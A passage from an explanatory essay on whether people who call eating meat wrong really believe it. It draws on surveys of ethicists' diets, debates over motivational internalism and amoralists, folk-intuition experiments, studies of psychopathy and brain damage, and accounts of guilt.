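Real people don't always fit the table neatly. A craving can be as strong on Monday as on Friday, one person can fit two rows, and the friend's question might change how confident the person is. The last column is still a useful test because it removes the temptation. If a man says that eating meat is wrong but still chooses it half the time when he has nothing to lose by avoiding it, weakness of will doesn't explain his choice.

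### Ethics professors and their dinners

Researchers can't easily run such tests on hundreds of people, but they can study how often people's conduct conflicts with their stated views. Schwitzgebel and Rust compared the ethicists in their survey with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments to find out whether people who reflect on ethics professionally behave any better. They considered the possibility that such reflection leads people to moral truths without changing their conduct. Their figures for eating the meat of mammals seem at first to fit this possibility.

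| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating it as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Average number of meals with it per week | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Reported never eating it | 27% | 20% | 13% |

The ethicists were about three times as likely as the non-philosophers to call eating meat bad, but only a little less likely to say they had eaten it the evening before. Of the 187 ethicists, 70 said they had, which was not detectably different from the share in either of the other groups. According to *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat* (2009), a blog post about the survey, the researchers expected this question to give a truer picture than the one about a typical week.

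The ethicists may still have meant what they said. Their average rating was 4.0 on a scale where 5 meant neutral and 3 meant "somewhat morally bad", so as a group they disapproved only mildly, and hunger or a modest reason could outweigh mild disapproval. They were also rating *regularly* eating meat, and eating it at one meal doesn't make it a regular habit. Twelve professors across the three groups gave the most severe rating, and none of them had eaten meat the evening before. Twelve is a small number, but the result is what we would expect if people who strongly condemn eating meat tend to avoid it.

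The milder critics of eating meat are more puzzling. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Young Female Philosophers Must Feel Bad About All That Meat They Eat*, reports that 78% of respondents who never ate the meat of mammals called eating it bad, compared with 32% of those who sometimes did. But among those who ate it at all, he found little if any relation between calling it bad and eating less of it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the meat-eaters who called it bad were all weighing a moral reason against other reasons, because even a reason too weak to make someone a vegetarian should make them eat less meat.

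These figures depend on what professors said about their own diets. Schwitzgebel and Rust could check behaviour directly for student emails, by sending professors up to three messages that appeared to come from students. More than 80% of each group had said that not consistently answering students is morally bad. The professors who said so answered 63% of the messages and the others answered 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email and had received all three messages, only 31% answered all three. Some later said that they had taken "student" to mean someone whose name they recognised, so self-flattery does not explain all of the gap between what professors claimed and what they did. People can also leave emails unanswered because they forget, which is no sign that they lack the belief, but forgetting is less likely to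 explain why someone eats meat.

In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, a later overview, Schwitzgebel and Rust conclude that ethicists are as likely as other professors to act in line with the moral views they express. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, and again found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues. Meat was the exception. Ethicists condemned eating it more strongly than the other professors did and also reported eating less of it, and 30% of them were strict vegetarians by the survey's definition, close to the American figure of 27%. Klugman, in *Are ethicists more or less ethical*, complains that the replication did not independently check what people reported. He adds that people may fall short of their standards for reasons outside their control. For example, someone who thinks that people should phone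 their mothers may not have phoned hers for years because her mother is dead. This second objection matters for several of the survey's questions, but less for the one about meat, because few professors have to eat it.

### Imagined choices and real ones

What people say they would do can differ from what they actually do. In 2018, Dries Bostyn and colleagues published an experiment in which participants could let five mice receive an electric shock or divert it to a single mouse. The shock was fake, but the participants didn't know that. People who only imagined the choice were about twice as likely to let the five mice be shocked as people who had the mice in front of them. Participants' answers to other hypothetical dilemmas didn't predict what they did with the mice, but did help predict how they thought and felt about the decision.

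The experiment gives us reason to distrust people's predictions about their own behavior. It doesn't show that anyone acted against a moral belief, because saying what you would do is different from saying what is wrong. Someone could think it wrong to shock the single mouse, correctly report that view, and be mistaken only in expecting to act on it.

### Whether endorsing a claim is enough for believing it

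Even if we knew everything that Schwartz and Inbar's colleague would say and do, philosophers could disagree about whether he believes that eating meat is wrong. Intellectualists hold that sincerely endorsing a claim on reflection is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, defends the opposing view, which he calls pragmatic. On this view, fully believing something also requires living accordingly.

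The best argument for intellectualism is that beliefs respond to evidence in a way that habits and gut reactions don't. Tamar Gendler imagines a visitor on a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon who says it will hold her but trembles anyway. If she learned the glass was cracked, she would immediately stop saying she was safe, but no amount of reassurance from the staff stops the trembling. Gendler concludes that the visitor believes what she says. Similarly, if the colleague objects to meat because animals suffer, proof that cows feel nothing would presumably end his objection to beef without changing his appetite for it.

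Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, replies that what people say on reflection also responds only unevenly to evidence. His character Rich says there is nothing objectionable about eating meat. No testimony about the industry's cruelty will change what he says, but a visit to a slaughterhouse would, even though he would see only what people had already told him about. Unreflective tendencies can respond to experience too. Marley-Payne cites a study in which white students became less biased while sharing a room with a black student. He makes a similar point about inference: people often fail to combine things they could state separately, while a tennis player can combine what he knows about his opponent with what he sees of the ball, faster than conscious thought would allow. Since neither reflective nor unreflective states are perfectly sophisticated, he would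 count any sufficiently sophisticated state that guides action as a belief.

This is a good reply to Gendler, but it has less force for meat-eating than for bias. An employer who says that all races are equal but marks down applicants with typically black names is treating those applicants as less able, which suggests that he holds a conflicting opinion. A man who orders a steak may simply want it, without treating eating it as morally acceptable. Chisholm's point applies here too, since we can't infer a belief from the order without knowing what the man desires.

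In a commentary on the paper, Keith Frankish argues that people have reflective beliefs, which guide them when consciously called to mind, and non-reflective beliefs, which operate by default. A biased teacher might campaign for fair grading when she thinks about equality and undermark black students when she doesn't. Marley-Payne thinks people's states conflict in more ways than these two kinds of belief can capture. He suggests that people believe things relative to tasks. The colleague might then believe, for the purposes of teaching and voting but not shopping, that eating meat is wrong. This describes his behavior but doesn't explain why he shops as he does.

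Schwitzgebel's essay is about how best to use the word "belief". His main example is Daniel, a graduate student who passionately maintains that low-wage workers deserve as much respect as the well paid. Yet Daniel is stiff and condescending with the people who clear his table, and he spontaneously defers to doctors and engineers. Schwitzgebel thinks the facts about Daniel don't settle whether he believes in equal respect, so we may decide on practical grounds. He argues that "belief", as one of the central words in philosophy, should name what matters most, which he takes to be the whole pattern of how a person acts, reacts and thinks. He would call the reflective part "judgment". He adds that if endorsement were enough for belief, people could credit themselves with admirable beliefs without ever examining how they live.

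Schwitzgebel considers the objection that this could let Daniel off too lightly. If Daniel doesn't fully believe in equal respect, his rudeness conflicts less with his beliefs, and he may feel less pressure to change. Schwitzgebel doubts that many people would reason this way. He also points out that a person's conduct is sometimes wiser than his stated opinion, in which case it is good for him to feel less pressure to follow that opinion.

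A more serious difficulty is that, on the pragmatic view, a failure of will can count as a partial lack of belief. Consider a man who asks his wife not to buy bacon, votes for stricter farm laws and still eats a bacon sandwich most Saturdays. The sandwiches are part of how he lives, so they count to some extent against his believing that eating meat is wrong, even though his other conduct makes sense only if he does believe it. Schwitzgebel can reply that his request to his wife, his vote and any regret he feels are also part of the pattern, and that most of the pattern still fits the belief. But then, to judge whether people who act against their words believe what they say, we have to find out how much else in their lives fits it. Where the result is mixed, Schwitzgebel prefers to say that the person is in between believing and not believing.

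### Half-credit for knowing better

Some people would give the Saturday bacon-eater no credit for believing the act is wrong. The Confucian philosopher Wang Yangming, whom Schwitzgebel discusses, held that someone who really knew it was wrong to neglect his parents would not neglect them. Wang considered "I know what's right but find it hard to do" a common excuse. Schwitzgebel is more lenient and suggests that heartfelt judgments may deserve half or quarter credit, especially if the person feels guilty.

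Ordinary observers also give people some credit for thinking that their own act is wrong. Schwartz and Inbar asked Americans about people who do mildly immoral things, such as littering, speeding or eating meat. Some descriptions said that the person thought the act was wrong, some said that he didn't, and others left his opinion out. In three studies with 302, 391 and 1,092 participants, participants rated the moral character of people who thought their own act was wrong higher than that of people whose opinion was left out. They rated those who saw nothing wrong with it lower. But they also judged the act itself to be more wrong when the person doing it thought it was wrong. All of these effects were small, less than half a point on a seven-point scale.

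The character ratings seem to depend on metadesires. Participants assumed that someone who thinks littering is wrong doesn't really want to litter, and this assumption statistically accounted for the better ratings. They probably judged the act more harshly because they think people shouldn't violate their own standards, though Schwartz and Inbar didn't measure that directly.

In effect, participants treated these people as weak-willed. That is generous, since a person can think an act is wrong and still be content to do it, and some of the descriptions said that the person did it often. The researchers also told participants what each person believed, so the results don't show whether observers would have inferred the belief from the person's conduct. Outside an experiment, observers usually have to rely on what someone says, and he has something to gain by saying that he thinks the act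 is wrong. He may lose that benefit if he also condemns others. In earlier research that Schwartz and Inbar describe, people who publicly condemned a behaviour while admitting to it themselves were no better liked than people who simply did it. A man who eats bacon could therefore protect his reputation by calling it wrong, admitting that he eats it and not condemning others who do, even if he doesn't believe that it is wrong.

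## Must a moral belief move the person who holds it?

Someone who eats bacon and regrets it has at least some motivation to stop. Someone who calls eating meat wrong but has no such motivation is a harder case. Faraci and McPherson (2017), in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, report that vegan philosophers often meet people who say they are convinced they ought to be vegan but aren't motivated. These people often seem sincere.

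Motivational internalism, in its simple form, holds that anyone who judges an act wrong necessarily has some motivation not to do it, so someone with no such motivation doesn't really believe the act is wrong. The motivation can be too weak to win, so the view allows for weak-willed people who do what they judge to be wrong. But it would be false if there could be even one person who judged an act wrong and had no motivation to avoid it. Externalists think such a person is possible. They accept that moral judgments usually motivate people, but they explain this by something beyond the judgment itself, such as a desire to do what is right.

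If simple internalism is true, a complete lack of motivation proves that someone doesn't hold the belief, whereas if externalism is true, it is at most evidence that they don't.

Michael Smith defends internalism by pointing out how closely motivation follows changes in moral belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), Jones protests outside an abortion clinic until Thomson convinces her that abortion is permissible. We would expect her to stop protesting. Smith thinks externalists can explain this only by saying that Jones has a general desire to do whatever is right. He objects that a good person helps a friend because the friend needs help, and that caring only about doing the right thing as such would be "a fetish or moral vice".

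Externalists reply that a person can care about both her friend and doing right. Faraci and McPherson add that most people have many motives that tend to favour what they think they ought to do, such as kindness, respect, prudence and a wish to be able to justify themselves. This would also explain why moral beliefs about food often fail to motivate people. Few people feel much for distant animals, or feel that there is anything wrong with drinking milk, so the usual motives are weak or absent. The reply seems to succeed, because Smith's argument shows only that moral belief and motivation are reliably connected, and a mixture of common motives could explain that connection.

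### Smith's three claims

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith describes three claims that are each plausible but seem inconsistent:

1. Moral judgments are beliefs about how things are.
2. Moral judgments necessarily motivate.
3. Beliefs alone can't motivate. Motivation also requires a desire, and no belief guarantees that a person has one.

Philosophers call the third claim the Humean theory of motivation, after David Hume. The belief that an antibiotic will cure an infection doesn't move a patient to take it unless she wants to be cured. If moral judgments are beliefs like this one, it is hard to see how they could motivate everyone who makes them. A universal desire to do what is right would explain how, but we would then have to explain why everyone who makes moral judgments must have that desire.

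Non-cognitivists reject the first claim. If judging an act wrong is already something like wanting people not to do it, they don't need to explain how the judgment is connected to motivation.

Externalists such as David Brink and Peter Railton deny that moral judgments necessarily motivate the people who make them. In their view, a moral judgment is a belief that motivates only people with suitable desires, though these desires may be common and deeply rooted in human nature.

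John McDowell and Thomas Nagel reject the third claim because they think a moral belief can motivate someone without a separate desire. Russ Shafer-Landau agrees, and gives a non-moral example of a woman who enrols in law school because she mistakenly believes that she wants to be a lawyer. He thinks her belief moved her, since she never had the desire. Humeans can answer that she wanted something else, perhaps to please her parents, which seems at least as natural an explanation. Shafer-Landau also rejects the second claim, because he thinks exhaustion or depression can stop a moral belief from motivating.

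Smith himself tries to keep all three claims by refining them. He holds that to judge an act right is to believe that we would want ourselves to do it if we were fully rational. A rational person who believes this will come to want to do the act. An irrational person may not, so Smith's version of the second claim applies only to rational people.

### The politician who stopped caring

In 1979, Michael Stocker described a case that persuaded many philosophers to weaken or abandon simple internalism. In his youth, a politician cared a great deal about suffering around the world and worked to relieve it. Now he cares only about his family and close friends. He remembers his past and knows he could still do a lot for others, but he no longer has any desire to.

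A simple internalist can say that the politician still has a trace of motivation, too faint for him to notice. This is hard to disprove, which makes the view hard to test. Alternatively, the internalist can say that the politician no longer thinks he ought to help. Stocker himself mentions that the politician may believe he has done enough, and decades of work could reasonably satisfy a duty to help the poor. A duty not to lie is different, since past honesty doesn't excuse a new lie. A dishonest person who has lost all interest in honesty would therefore be a better test.

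Other internalists say that a moral judgment must motivate the person who makes it, but only under certain conditions. The table compares the main versions on the assumption that the politician still says he ought to help. It also includes a person who has used moral words all her life without ever caring about morality.

| A moral judgment must motivate | The jaded politician | The person who never cared |
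|---|---|---|
| Always | Doesn't really judge that he ought to help, or has some faint motivation | Makes no moral judgments |
| In people who are rational | May judge that he ought to help, but is then irrational | May make moral judgments, but is then irrational |
| In people who are psychologically normal | May judge that he ought to help, if his change counts as abnormal | Doubtful, since her moral words never had the usual link to motivation |
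| In people who are good and strong-willed | May judge that he ought to help, but is no longer so good | May make moral judgments, but isn't good |
| In a community as a whole | May judge that he ought to help | May make moral judgments, if the people around her are generally motivated by theirs |

The rational version works well for depression. A depressed man may fail to do what he thinks is right, but he also fails to do what he thinks would cheer him up, so his motives don't fit his own view of things. The politician's motives, by contrast, seem to fit together, since he wants to look after his family and does so effectively. Internalists could call him irrational simply because his moral judgments don't motivate him, but that would make their claim true by definition and uninformative about moral judgment in particular.

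Similarly, an externalist can accept the version about good people, because being good partly consists in caring about what is right. The version about normal people is a more substantial claim, but it is unclear what "normal" means. It can't mean "typical", since internalists mean to describe what moral judgment is, not just what most people are like. They think we can understand unmotivated judgments only as departures from a pattern in which judgment and motivation go together. Some internalists therefore look to the person's own past, and would count the politician's present judgment as moral because his earlier ones motivated him.

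The community version is the weakest. To support it, philosophers imagine a planet whose inhabitants speak something just like English and say that they "ought" to save the dying, but have never been at all motivated to do what they say they ought to. The example is meant to prompt the intuition that their "ought" doesn't mean what ours does. Faraci and McPherson doubt that this intuition shows much, because the case is so strange. People presumably talk about what they ought to do because they care about things like cooperation and their own welfare, and it is hard to imagine why anyone who cared about none of this would start talking this way.

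These weaker versions are easier to defend, but an observer can infer less from them. On the community version, a woman who says that eating meat is wrong but has no motivation to avoid it could still believe what she says, as long as moral judgments generally motivate the people around her.

### Meaning only what others call "wrong"

The person who never cared is an amoralist, someone who seems to judge acts right or wrong but isn't moved at all by those judgments. R. M. Hare suggested that amoralists use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. When an amoralist says that stealing is wrong, she means only that other people call it "wrong". A criminal who hopes for a lighter sentence may use the word in this sense when he tells the judge he knows he did wrong.

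Hare's suggestion clearly fits some people, but externalists deny that it fits everyone. Bromwich's *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism* describes one of their examples, from Richard Joyce. Eugenie has a good upbringing and a sensitive moral sense until a group of libertines corrupts her. Afterwards she still calls charity "good" and debauchery "wicked", but she is now repelled by what she calls good and attracted to what she calls wicked. Only her motives seem to have changed. It would be odd if the meaning of her words had also changed without her noticing.

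As another test, suppose the unmoved meat-eater lives in a town where nearly everyone thinks eating meat is fine. When she calls it wrong, she can't mean that her neighbours call it wrong. She might mean that her vegan friends do, or that her neighbours would if they applied their other principles consistently. But if she works out for herself what those principles imply about animals, and sticks to her conclusion when her friends disagree, her thinking is hard to distinguish from ordinary moral reasoning, except that it doesn't motivate her.

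Bromwich has a different objection to such examples. She thinks externalists assume that anyone who applies a moral word to the right things understands it. To challenge this, she borrows a character from Tyler Burge and names him Albert. Albert can pick out sofas as well as anyone, but has become convinced that they are works of art or religious objects and that most would collapse if people sat on them. He applies the word "sofa" correctly but doesn't understand what a sofa is. Likewise, an amoralist might label acts correctly without understanding what it is for an act to be wrong.

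This shows that correct labelling isn't enough for understanding, but not that the amoralist lacks anything she needs for it. We say that Albert misunderstands sofas because he has a bizarre theory about them, whereas an amoralist can say everything about wrongness that other people say. Bromwich accepts this difference and claims only that externalists can't take the amoralist's understanding for granted.

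### What people say about unmoved believers

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what people would ordinarily say about such cases. In one survey of 102 specialists in metaethics, 45 favoured internalism and 37 favoured externalism. Several researchers have therefore put such cases to people with no stake in the dispute.

Shaun Nichols told 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal who has killed people for their money and says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Asked whether John really understands that hurting others is wrong, 85% said yes. Nichols took this as evidence against internalism, the view that a moral belief must move the person who holds it. When Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues repeated the study word for word with 93 people recruited online, only 48% said yes (*Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, 2014).

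They also criticised the design because the story leaves open whether John has some weak motivation not to hurt people, and because his crimes are so serious that participants may have wanted to hold him responsible. They added that a person can understand that others regard an act as wrong without believing that it is wrong.

In their own studies, a woman called Anna chooses between two identical phones at the same price. If she takes the left one, $20 will go to starving children. She classifies not taking it as "morally wrong", but she has no desire to take it and feels no guilt. The researchers varied the explanation for her indifference. They asked some participants whether Anna understands that not choosing the left phone is wrong, and others whether she believes it. In a comparison story, Anna is tempted by the colour of the other phone, struggles with herself and gives in.

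| Anna's situation | Say she understands | Say she believes |
|---|---|---|
| She struggles, gives in and later feels guilty | 85% | 80% |
| A personal crisis has left her listless | 81% | 70% |
| She lacks compassion and empathy | 76% | 46% |
| She only follows how others use the word "wrong" | 51% | 45% |
| The story gives no explanation | 55% | 36% |

People seem to expect moral beliefs to motivate, except when something like a crisis explains why they don't. Some of the groups were small, with about 40 people, and some differences between neighbouring rows are not statistically reliable. Björnsson and colleagues tentatively conclude that most people think of moral belief in an internalist way. They add that some people who said the unempathetic Anna believes it may have meant only a secondhand sort of belief, since just as many said the same of the Anna who merely follows other people's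 usage.

However, an externalist can also explain the low figures. Participants may have taken Anna's indifference as a sign that she didn't mean what she said, just as they might if a friend said she was terrified of spiders while letting one walk up her arm. The wording may have encouraged this, because the stories say that Anna "classifies" acts as "morally wrong", with the words in quotation marks, which already sounds as if she is keeping her distance from the judgment.

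Strandberg and Björklund, in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, got very different results, although both also worked on the studies of Anna and the phones. They told 176 people, nearly all students, about an Anna who watches a programme about famine and isn't motivated at all to give money, and asked whether she could think she is morally required to give some. In the basic story, 76% said yes. The figure was 79% when the story described her as mentally healthy, 79% as deeply depressed, 60% as apathetic and 42% as a psychopath.

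These answers fit poorly with the versions of internalism that cover only rational or normal people. If those versions were true, we would expect more people to say yes about the depressed Anna than about the healthy one. The low figure for the psychopath came mainly from participants who hadn't studied philosophy. Strandberg and Björklund suggest that these participants thought a person without empathy couldn't make moral judgments. In a further study, 81% accepted that a whole society might think certain acts morally required even though none of its members was ever motivated to do them.

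The word "could" probably explains part of the contrast with the other studies. Someone can think it unlikely that Anna has the belief and still say that she could have it. "Could" may also mean only that nothing in the story rules the belief out, which is much weaker than the possibility philosophers are arguing about.

### Thin and thick belief

Buckwalter and Turri's *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* argues that internalists and externalists are talking about different kinds of belief. A thin belief only requires storing something as true. A thick belief requires more, such as endorsing the claim emotionally, avowing it or acting on it. The paper cites an earlier study in which participants judged the case of Karen, whose parents taught her that the sun goes round the earth. She still accepts this, but she gives the correct answer in a physics exam. Nearly half of the participants said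 that Karen knows the earth goes round the sun but doesn't believe it. On Buckwalter and Turri's account, she has a thin belief that the earth goes round the sun, but not a thick one.

Participants read stories about a man called Michael, including a version of Stocker's politician. In another story he works in a sandwich shop, becomes bitter after missing several promotions, and lies about his overtime whenever he is sure he won't be caught. In both stories he remembers his reasons for behaving better but no longer has any motivation to. A non-moral story was about Connie, a copy editor who has stopped correcting misplaced commas. Some participants had to say whether the character "believes" that he or she ought to act differently, and others whether, "at least on some level", the character "thinks" so.

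| Character | "Believes" | "At least on some level" thinks |
|---|---|---|
| Jaded politician | 60% | 78% |
| Politician who won't help even at almost no cost to himself | 46% | 69% |
| Copy editor | 65% | 87% |
| Lying sandwich-shop worker | 17% | 76% |
| The same worker, aware of no valid moral reason against honesty | 16% | 55% |
| Politician who has always served the rich | 0% | 6% |

Buckwalter and Turri conclude that internalism is right about thick belief and externalism about thin belief, so the dispute is merely verbal. Participants' responses to the case of the politician who has always served the rich show that they didn't attribute a belief "on some level" to just anyone.

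But the two questions differ in more than the verb. The phrase "at least on some level" invites people to say yes even if the thought is faint or half-conscious, and it may account for most of the effect. When Björnsson and colleagues asked whether the unempathetic Anna "believes" or "herself thinks" that her choice is wrong, the figures were 46% and 49%. To isolate the effect of the verb, researchers would have to ask whether Michael believes it on some level and whether he thinks it without that qualification.

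The definition of thick belief also has a problem. If avowing a claim is one way to thicken a belief, then someone who sincerely declares every day that eating meat is wrong has a thick belief, even if she has no motivation to stop eating it. Internalism is guaranteed to be true only of beliefs that are thick because they include motivation, and externalists never denied that.

### Knowing without believing

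Nichols asked whether John understands that hurting people is wrong, whereas internalists usually talk about what people believe. Shields (2016), in *Moral internalism, amoralist skepticism and the factivity effect*, tested whether this difference matters. In one of his stories, a shop mistakenly charges Jane $15 for $150 headphones. She agrees with her friend that it is wrong to buy them at that price, but says she doesn't care at all about doing what is wrong, and buys them. Participants tended to say that Jane understands it is wrong but to deny that she believes it is. In a further test with 93 people, agreement on a seven-point scale averaged 6.0 for the statement that Jane "knows" she shouldn't buy them and 2.7 for the statement that she "thinks" so. The low rating for "thinks" is another reason to doubt that the word alone brings thin belief to mind.

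Shields considered whether people agree more readily with "understands" than with "believes" because they take "understands" to mean knowing what others call wrong. To rule this out, he used stories about abortion and marijuana in which the characters discuss the lack of moral consensus. He analysed only the answers of the 77 of 400 participants who themselves thought the act in their story was wrong. They still attributed understanding more readily than belief.

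He found some support for a different explanation in a study of 139 people. Participants expected somewhat more guilt and regret from a character who "believes" that what she is doing is wrong than from one who "understands" that it is. They may therefore hesitate to attribute moral belief to someone they assume feels no guilt.

Most philosophers hold that knowing something involves believing it, so Jane can't know that buying the headphones is wrong without believing it. Either participants made a mistake or they use "believes" for something more demanding than philosophers do. Externalists often describe the amoralist as someone who "knows" that an act is wrong, which makes her seem more plausible, but whether she holds a moral belief shouldn't depend on the choice of verb.

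### Psychopathy and brain damage

Psychopaths might provide better evidence than imaginary people, since they can seem to be fully aware that their acts are wrong and not care. But early studies suggested that they have trouble distinguishing moral violations, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. If they don't grasp this difference, they may not have the concept of moral wrongness, in which case their indifference would not be evidence against internalism.

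Later work weakened this conclusion. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave prisoners a list of acts and told them how many were moral violations, so that nobody could make a good impression by condemning everything. Prisoners' overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they sorted the acts. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld found only small associations between psychopathy and differences in moral judgment. Psychopaths may therefore know about as well as other people which acts count as morally wrong. But someone could sort acts correctly while using "wrong" in Hare's inverted-commas sense. A criminal record doesn't show a complete lack of moral motivation either, because strong impulses can outweigh weak scruples.

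Adina Roskies thinks people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, are a clearer counterexample. She argues in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003) that these patients refute any version of internalism strong enough to be interesting. They do well on tests of intelligence and reasoning and answer moral questions much as other people do, but often fail to act on their answers. They also lack the change in skin conductance that emotionally charged pictures normally produce, which Roskies takes as evidence that they have no motivation.

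Critics have questioned nearly every step of this argument. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine argue that the patients lack moral concepts, or use moral words only in the inverted-commas sense, or are motivated after all. The last possibility is serious because a missing skin response is better evidence of missing emotion than of missing motivation, and patients injured as adults aren't usually violent. Their moral judgments might still restrain them, though habit might explain the lack of violence equally well.

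Michael Cholbi accepts that the patients understand moral concepts but doubts that they have moral beliefs. He suggests that they reason hypothetically, like someone working out what would follow if slavery were wrong. Roskies replies in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (2006) that this can't explain their answers. Nobody can conclude that selling people is wrong from "if enslaving people is wrong, so is selling them" without also accepting that enslaving people is wrong. If Cholbi says that the patients only suppose that it is wrong, he has to explain why a brain injury would turn all their old moral beliefs into suppositions with the same content.

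Cholbi also argues that people believe something only if they behave as believers characteristically do. Roskies objects that this is circular if "characteristically" means "always", since it then assumes the internalism that the patients are supposed to test. If it means only "usually", the patients could be exceptions. She suggests that the injury cuts a connection between moral thinking and the brain's emotional and motivational systems. She compares the patients to people with damage to the hippocampus, who can't form certain new memories but still believe what they remember from before the damage.

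This is a strong reply to Cholbi, but some evidence suggests that the patients' moral judgment isn't wholly intact. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, found that patients were unusually lenient toward people who try to harm someone and fail. That defect is limited, since a person can misjudge attempted murder and still think that murder is wrong. The patients also pose no problem for some weaker versions of internalism. Those injured as adults presumably had ordinary moral motivation beforehand, so an internalist who takes past motivation into account can treat them like Stocker's politician.

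Better tests could show whether the patients have any moral motivation. Suppose they showed that one patient has none, but she still says that selling people is wrong, gives reasons, applies the principle to new cases, changes her mind when shown a mistake, and sometimes disagrees with everyone around her. An externalist would say that she makes moral judgments without being motivated by them. A simple internalist would say that she makes only something very like moral judgments. They could agree about every scan, answer and action and still disagree about this, because only the internalist counts motivation as part of moral judgment.

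To make progress, they would first have to agree on what else a state must do to count as a moral judgment. Björnsson and colleagues suggest considering how essential motivation is to ordinary moral thinking, and whether it is useful to group unmotivated judgments with the rest. Brain research could help answer these questions. If patients lost all moral motivation but for decades still reasoned about new moral problems as well as anyone, there would be good reason to classify their judgments with other people's. If their moral thinking gradually deteriorated, or came to follow what people around them said, motivation would look more like part of what makes a judgment moral. Roskies notes that people who suffer the damage early in life fail to learn moral concepts, which suggests that this part of the brain matters for acquiring them, even if adults can keep them without it.

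## What do guilt and reluctance show?

Feelings can seem more trustworthy than words, because people can't easily produce or suppress them. If a man says that eating meat is fine but feels bad whenever he does it, his friends may suspect that he really believes it is wrong. Whether they are right depends partly on what he is feeling, since people can feel bad about an act in several ways without thinking they have done wrong.

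### Telling guilt from other bad feelings

A person can tremble or have a tight stomach from guilt, fear or shame, so bodily sensations don't distinguish these feelings well. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguishes them by how the person would explain the feeling. If the man says he is worried about being evicted for cooking meat, he is afraid rather than guilty. To count as guilt, his feeling needs an explanation that involves a moral idea, for example that he has wronged an animal. He has to accept the explanation, but it doesn't have to be correct.

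Rawls also considers what people expect from others and what would relieve the feeling. Someone who feels guilty expects resentment and wants to make amends, whereas someone who feels ashamed expects contempt and wants to prove himself. The same act can cause both feelings, as when a cheat feels guilty about the people he cheated and ashamed of being someone who cheats. The table applies this approach to the man who has just eaten a lamb chop, and adds disgust and bare reluctance.

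| Feeling | How he might explain it | What would relieve it | Does it require a thought of wrongdoing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | A lamb suffered for his dinner | Making amends | Usually, but philosophers dispute whether it always does |
| Shame | He is too weak to keep a resolution | Keeping the next one | No, only of falling short |
| Disgust | There was blood on the plate | Getting rid of the plate | No |
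| Fear | His landlady may find out | Learning that she won't | No |
| Regret | The chop gave him heartburn | Feeling well again | No |
| Bare reluctance | He can't explain it | Hard to say | No |

People also use the word "guilty" loosely. A man who says he feels guilty about eating a bacon sandwich may only mean that he has broken his diet. Meriste (2025), in *The Emotion of Guilt*, treats failures like this as breaches of a personal morality, which a person need not apply to anyone else. The man's guilt would then reflect the standards he sets for himself, but it would not show that he thinks eating bacon is wrong.

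People who feel guilty but deny that they did anything wrong are harder to interpret. Meriste discusses drivers who killed someone in an accident that wasn't their fault, and survivors of disasters that killed others who deserved to live just as much. On the traditional view, guilt always involves a thought of having done wrong. Its defenders can say that these people feel something other than guilt, or that they irrationally believe they are to blame. The philosopher John Deigh suggests that part of a person's mind may believe that the person is to blame, even though the person as a whole does not.

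That may well be true of some drivers. Meriste objects that we can't assume it of all of them, because the traditional view explains guilt by the belief that one has done wrong. If we then infer the belief from the guilt alone, we argue in a circle, and nothing the driver tells us could count against the view. The same objection applies to the man's friends if his guilt is their only reason for thinking he believes eating meat is wrong.

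Patricia Greenspan offers a weaker version of the traditional view, on which someone who feels guilty thinks of herself as responsible for a wrong but need not accept that she is. Meriste departs further from the tradition by connecting guilt with involvement in something morally bad, such as undeserved harm, whether or not anyone acted wrongly. If Meriste is right, someone could feel guilty that a lamb died for his dinner while believing that he was entitled to eat it. His guilt would be good evidence that he sees something bad in the lamb's death, but weaker evidence that he thinks eating it was wrong.

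### Feeling guilty and thinking that guilt makes sense

Philosophers called sentimentalists hold that emotions are central to moral judgment. They disagree about what role emotions play, and so about how much a feeling reveals about someone's moral beliefs.

Jesse Prinz holds that moral judgments consist of emotional dispositions. On his account, a person who disapproves of eating meat is disposed to feel emotions such as anger when others eat it and guilt when she eats it herself. When she judges on some occasion that eating meat is wrong, her judgment is an emotion that comes from this disposition. A calm vegetarian can still disapprove of eating meat, as long as she would feel such emotions in the right circumstances.

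Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, explains that Prinz thinks psychological evidence shows emotional responses are both necessary and sufficient for moral judgment. Prinz concludes that moral judgments consist of such responses. But even if the two always occurred together, they might not be the same thing, because emotions might always cause moral judgments or always result from them.

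Allan Gibbard holds that to think an act wrong is to think that it makes sense to feel guilty for doing it and to resent others who do it, unless they have an excuse. In his view, to think that a feeling makes sense is to accept norms that permit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) describes accepting a norm as a tendency to act or feel in ways that one is prepared to avow when discussing what to do. It is not a belief about a fact. On Gibbard's view, a person can therefore think an act wrong without feeling guilty about it, if she accepts that guilt would make sense.

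Alston's charge of circularity would also apply to Gibbard's account if feeling guilty already involved judging that one had done wrong. Howard Nye also explains moral concepts by the emotions that fit them, and in *Morality and the Bearing of Apt Feelings on Wise Choices* he expects this charge to be perhaps the greatest source of opposition to his approach. The cases of the drivers and survivors help both philosophers because they suggest that people can feel guilt without judging that they have done wrong.

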